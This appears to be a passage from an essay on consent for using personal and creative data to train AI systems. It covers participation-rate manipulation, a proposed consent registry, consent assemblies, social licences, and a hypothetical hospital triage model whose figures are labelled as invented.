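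*What makes clinical machine learning fair?* warns that groups missing from the training data may get worse care, and recommends that developers document how the patients in the data differ from those a hospital treats. Good average performance can hide worse results for some groups. *Fairness in the prediction of acute postoperative pain using machine learning models* used the records of 14,263 orthopaedic patients in Florida to predict who would have high levels of pain after surgery. The overall results were promising, but the model was biased by age, race, neighbourhood deprivation and type of insurance. The study's abstract does not link these biases to refusals, but they show why a hospital has to check a model's performance for each group separately.

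*How To Think About End-to-End Encryption and AI* (2024) notes that opting out puts pressure on large companies only if many people do it. A member of an under-represented group might therefore contribute to a system she opposes so that it at least works for people like her, and an observer would count her as a supporter.

A majority's participation cannot settle a minority's rights, because contributors can waive only their own claims. Suppose 95% of patients contribute data to a model that predicts who will miss appointments, and the hospital double-books the patients the model flags. If most of the flagged patients are homeless or disabled, the participation rate has no bearing on whether the hospital treats them fairly. A majority can reasonably decide matters on which nobody has a claim to a particular answer, such as whether reminders come by text or by letter, but someone still has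 to judge which matters those are.

### Manipulating the rate

Once a contribution rate has consequences, people have a reason to change it. Suppose a regulator lets a company train on customers' messages only if 60% of them agree, and 45% agree when they have to tick an empty box. If the company ticked the box in advance, and this had the average effect Jachimowicz and colleagues found for defaults, the rate would rise by 27 percentage points to 72%. The company could also raise the rate by paying people £5, hiding the refusal button in a menu, describing training as "improving your experience", or asking only its most loyal customers.

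Campaigners can lower the participation rate. If they tell customers accurately what the company plans to do, the rate falls for a good reason. If they falsely claim that the company will publish customers' messages, or ask people to refuse as a punishment for something unrelated, the rate falls just as far but is weak evidence of what customers think about training.

The regulator could set the wording, the default and the payment. It could also have an independent body put the choice to a random sample, with each person's data used only if they agree. With 1,000 replies, the margin of error would be about 3 percentage points, and neither side would know whom to target. Both could still try to persuade the whole public, but that is normal in politics. Lower stakes would also help, because a company has more reason to manipulate a participation rate that can close its project than one that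 can only start an inquiry.

### Separate consent for separate uses

One proposed remedy is to replace a single yes with several narrower ones. Hutiri, Scheuerman and colleagues (2026), in *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in*, divide consent for creative work into three stages:

| Stage | What the artist agrees to | What she can control |
|---|---|---|
| Training | A developer may use her work to build a model | Only whether the work goes in |
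| Inference, when the model responds to a request | A user may ask for her work, voice or style | Which works, which changes to them, and for how long |
| Dissemination | The user may share the result | Where it appears and for what purpose |

Most of the proposal concerns inference, and the procedure has four steps:

1. A user types a request, and a program picks out any artists or works it refers to.
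2. A second program looks them up in a consent registry, a database of the conditions that rights holders have set.
3. The second program compares the request with those conditions. An artist or work that is not in the registry is off limits by default.
4. If the request meets every condition, the system produces the result and logs it so that the rights holder can receive credit and payment. Otherwise the user gets advice on changing the request.

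Rights holders can revoke their consent, change it or give it for a limited time. In the paper's worked example, a user asks for the song "Rolling in the Deep" in the voice of the musician Grimes. The system declines because Grimes allows people to use her voice only with their own original material. It would have accepted a song the user wrote and recorded.

Grimes's conditions come from a pilot with two music companies, but Hutiri and colleagues have only proposed the registry and the checking system. They acknowledge that nobody has established how accurate such checks could be. They work for Sony AI, whose parent group owns a large music catalogue and would benefit from a market in permissions.

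If someone built the registry, its records would be better evidence than a single training switch because they would show the same artist permitting one use and refusing another. They would also give a little guidance on how the system should behave, though only towards the artist's own work. An observer would still need to know how much each use paid the artist.

The proposal has gaps that matter outside music. A request for "anime style" names no artist whose permission the system could check, and a user might describe a singer's voice without naming her. Permission for training remains all or nothing. A patient's scan influences a model without anyone requesting it by name, so a registry that checks requests would not protect her. A hospital would need to ask her before training each single-purpose system. Hutiri and colleagues accept that some artists would refuse every option because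 they oppose any use of AI in creative work.

### Consent assemblies

Kyi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *From Clicks to Consensus*, think individuals cannot realistically study every request for their data. They propose that a randomly selected group should do so on everyone's behalf, in what they call a consent assembly. It would work as follows:

1. A regulator or company submits a written request that explains the planned use, the reasons for it and its possible effects.
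2. A neutral body, such as a data protection authority, sends out random invitations. It draws members by lot from those who volunteer, balancing the group by demographics and perhaps by attitudes to privacy. Ordinary citizens' assemblies invite about 10,000 to 30,000 people and end up with 30 to 200 members.
3. Members learn about the request from the company and from independent experts, and question them.
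4. They discuss the purpose first, and then whether their answer depends on the type of organisation or data.
5. They accept, accept with conditions or reject. Only recommendations with at least 75% support go forward.
6. A new group meets if the technology or the law changes, and individuals can opt out of the collective decision.

Nobody has yet tried the procedure. Kyi and colleagues describe their paper as theoretical and illustrate it with two invented cases. In one, a start-up wants to buy photos that people uploaded to several platforms, and the assembly includes non-users because they may appear in other people's photos. The assembly rejects the request, mainly because users could not have foreseen generative AI when they agreed to the platforms' terms. Kyi and colleagues made up this outcome, so it is not evidence of what a real assembly would decide.

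Citizens' assemblies are well established on other subjects, and Ireland has used them to consider abortion and same-sex marriage. The NHS deliberation on opt-outs also resembled the proposal, but its participants advised on policy and did not consent on anyone's behalf. Assemblies could correct for uninformed or hasty choices, and they could include people who are affected by a system but whose data it does not use. They would still leave out people who ignore the invitation, and those people may be the most distrustful.

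The 75% rule can also leave a use undecided, for example when 60% of members favour it, and the outcome then depends on what the rules allow in the meantime. Companies could also exploit the proposal's provision that lets them revise a rejected request and take it to a new assembly. If a weak proposal has a 10% chance of passing each time because of who happens to be drawn, it has about a 34% chance of passing at least once in four attempts. A limit on resubmissions would reduce this risk.

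It is doubtful that an assembly's decision counts as consent. On Simmons's account, its members can't consent for people who never authorised them. Kyi and colleagues suggest that, under European data protection law, assemblies might work better by setting defaults that individuals can accept or change. This role is more modest and more convincing. A default chosen after careful discussion is better than one chosen by the company, but it would still be hard to tell whether people who left it unchanged agreed with it.

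### Social licensing in practice

Practical work on social licences has gone further than either proposal. The term comes from mining. After dam failures in the Philippines in 1996 buried a village in toxic waste, the Canadian mining executive James Cooney said the industry needed a "social license to operate". Critics have since accused companies of using the idea for public relations and to avoid stricter regulation.

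Verhulst, Zable and colleagues (2025), in *Reimagining Data Governance for AI*, try to make it more concrete for data. Their procedure has three phases. A community first discusses six questions:

- why someone wants to reuse the data
- what data they want
- who may have access
- how people will oversee the use
- when the permission should be reviewed or end
- where the data will be kept

Lawyers or organisers then turn the answers into contract terms, and the report includes sample clauses for this. The last phase is enforcing the terms, but the toolkit has no tools for that yet.

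Organisers have tried parts of this approach. In a British experiment with 15 community choirs, singers voted on terms for licensing recordings to train AI, and strongly preferred crediting the choir over crediting individual members. In New York, residents discussed how institutions should reuse data during the Covid-19 pandemic. Verhulst and colleagues recommend piloting the full approach.

The Canadian project that used the fist rule had 20 participants, all of whom had advised health organisations or worked with health data. They submitted written views and met online for two two-hour sessions. They could revise their views in between, and 12 did. They agreed on three acceptable uses: treating the patient, improving the health system, and university research into disease and wellbeing. They also opposed the sale of someone else's identified data and any use with no public benefit.

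This agreement is less impressive because the organisers left out examples on which participants had already expressed irreconcilable views. The participants could not agree on which conditions were essential. A starting list of 40 grew to 85, of which 38 were essential to only one person. Burt, Cumyn and colleagues report in *Social Licence for Uses of Health Data* that participants also disagreed about data on marginalised groups, because some doubted that the proposed safeguards could work.

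One objection is that 20 people cannot speak for a country, especially when 12 of them have graduate degrees. Burt and colleagues reply that they were not trying to measure majority opinion. They published views held by only one or two participants because a minority may know about problems that others miss. They add in their full report that it is not a final answer and that Indigenous peoples' views need separate, Indigenous-led work.

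This is a good reply if the aim is to discover objections, but it does not help an organisation that wants permission. If 5% of the public has a particular objection, a random group of 20 has about a 64% chance of including someone who shares it. If 1% has it, the chance is only 18%. An objection is worth investigating even if only one person raises it, but a small group raising no objections does not show that the public has none. The procedure is therefore much better suited to prompting investigation than to deciding how much weight a view should get.

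### A hospital triage model

Suppose a hospital is considering three uses for a model it wants to train on emergency department records. The model could suggest to nurses which patients should see a doctor first, tell some patients to go home without seeing a doctor, or predict how many staff each shift needs.

The hospital writes to 6,000 former patients and randomly assigns 2,000 to each purpose. Every letter asks for the same records, says the hospital will train and keep the model itself, and offers no payment. The reply form has a yes box and a no box, both empty, and the hospital uses nobody's records unless they tick yes. It promises to use each person's records only for the purpose in her letter. The replies are invented:

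| Purpose | Yes | No | No reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggest who sees a doctor first | 52% | 8% | 40% |
| Send some patients home | 30% | 28% | 42% |
| Predict staffing | 53% | 7% | 40% |

Fixing the recipient and default while varying the purpose at random works as it did in the voice-recording example. It shows that people were less willing to contribute because the purpose was sending patients home, but not why that purpose put them off.

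Recording people's reasons helps explain the difference in refusals. Of the 560 people who refused the model that sends patients home, 390 write that a doctor should see everyone, and 170 mention privacy or distrust of the hospital. Of the 160 who refused the model that suggests an order, 20 object to the tool itself and 140 mention privacy or distrust. The two groups differ mainly in how many people object to the application, as expected from the design. This is good evidence but not conclusive, because some people may not have given their real reasons.

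**Sampling people who did not reply** can change the estimate of overall support. Among those who answered about sending patients home, 52% agreed. The hospital phones a random 100 of the 840 who did not answer and reaches 70, of whom 28 would agree and 42 would refuse. If those 70 are typical of everyone who did not reply, support among all 2,000 is about 47%, with a margin of error of roughly 5 points. The hospital can no longer claim a majority, and it still does not know the views of the 30 people it could not reach.

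**Consulting affected groups** can reveal problems the letter did not cover. The hospital meets disabled people, homeless people and patients who speak little English, including some who have never been there. It shows them a mock-up to keep the discussion focused. DARE UK's *A pilot public dialogue exploring views towards the development and use* (2026), on AI trained on sensitive data, reports that conversations frequently drifted to systems such as ChatGPT. Interpreters tell the hospital that staff write shorter notes about patients who speak little English. The hospital therefore tests the model separately on those patients and finds that it often underestimates how ill they are.

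The results give the hospital a strong reason to reconsider sending patients home, but it isn't obliged to stop at any particular percentage. It has to judge whether shorter queues justify the risk to people no doctor would see, and it decides to drop the idea.

It goes ahead with suggesting an order, and its engineers offer two settings for doing so. The table shows how many emergencies each setting would wrongly rank as non-urgent in 100,000 visits, 10,000 of them by patients who speak little English.

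| Setting | All missed emergencies | Missed among patients who speak little English |
|---|---|---|
| Fewest errors overall | 20 | 12 |
| Similar error rates for both groups | 26 | 3 |

The first setting misses six fewer emergencies than the second, but patients who speak little English bear most of the risk. The second spreads the risk almost evenly. The 52% who contributed their records did not choose between the two settings. The hospital could ask the public, but about nine in ten of its patients would be safer under the first setting, so a majority vote for it would not show that it was fair to the rest. The hospital's managers have to decide how much equal protection is worth, and they owe the patients who bear the extra risk an explanation.
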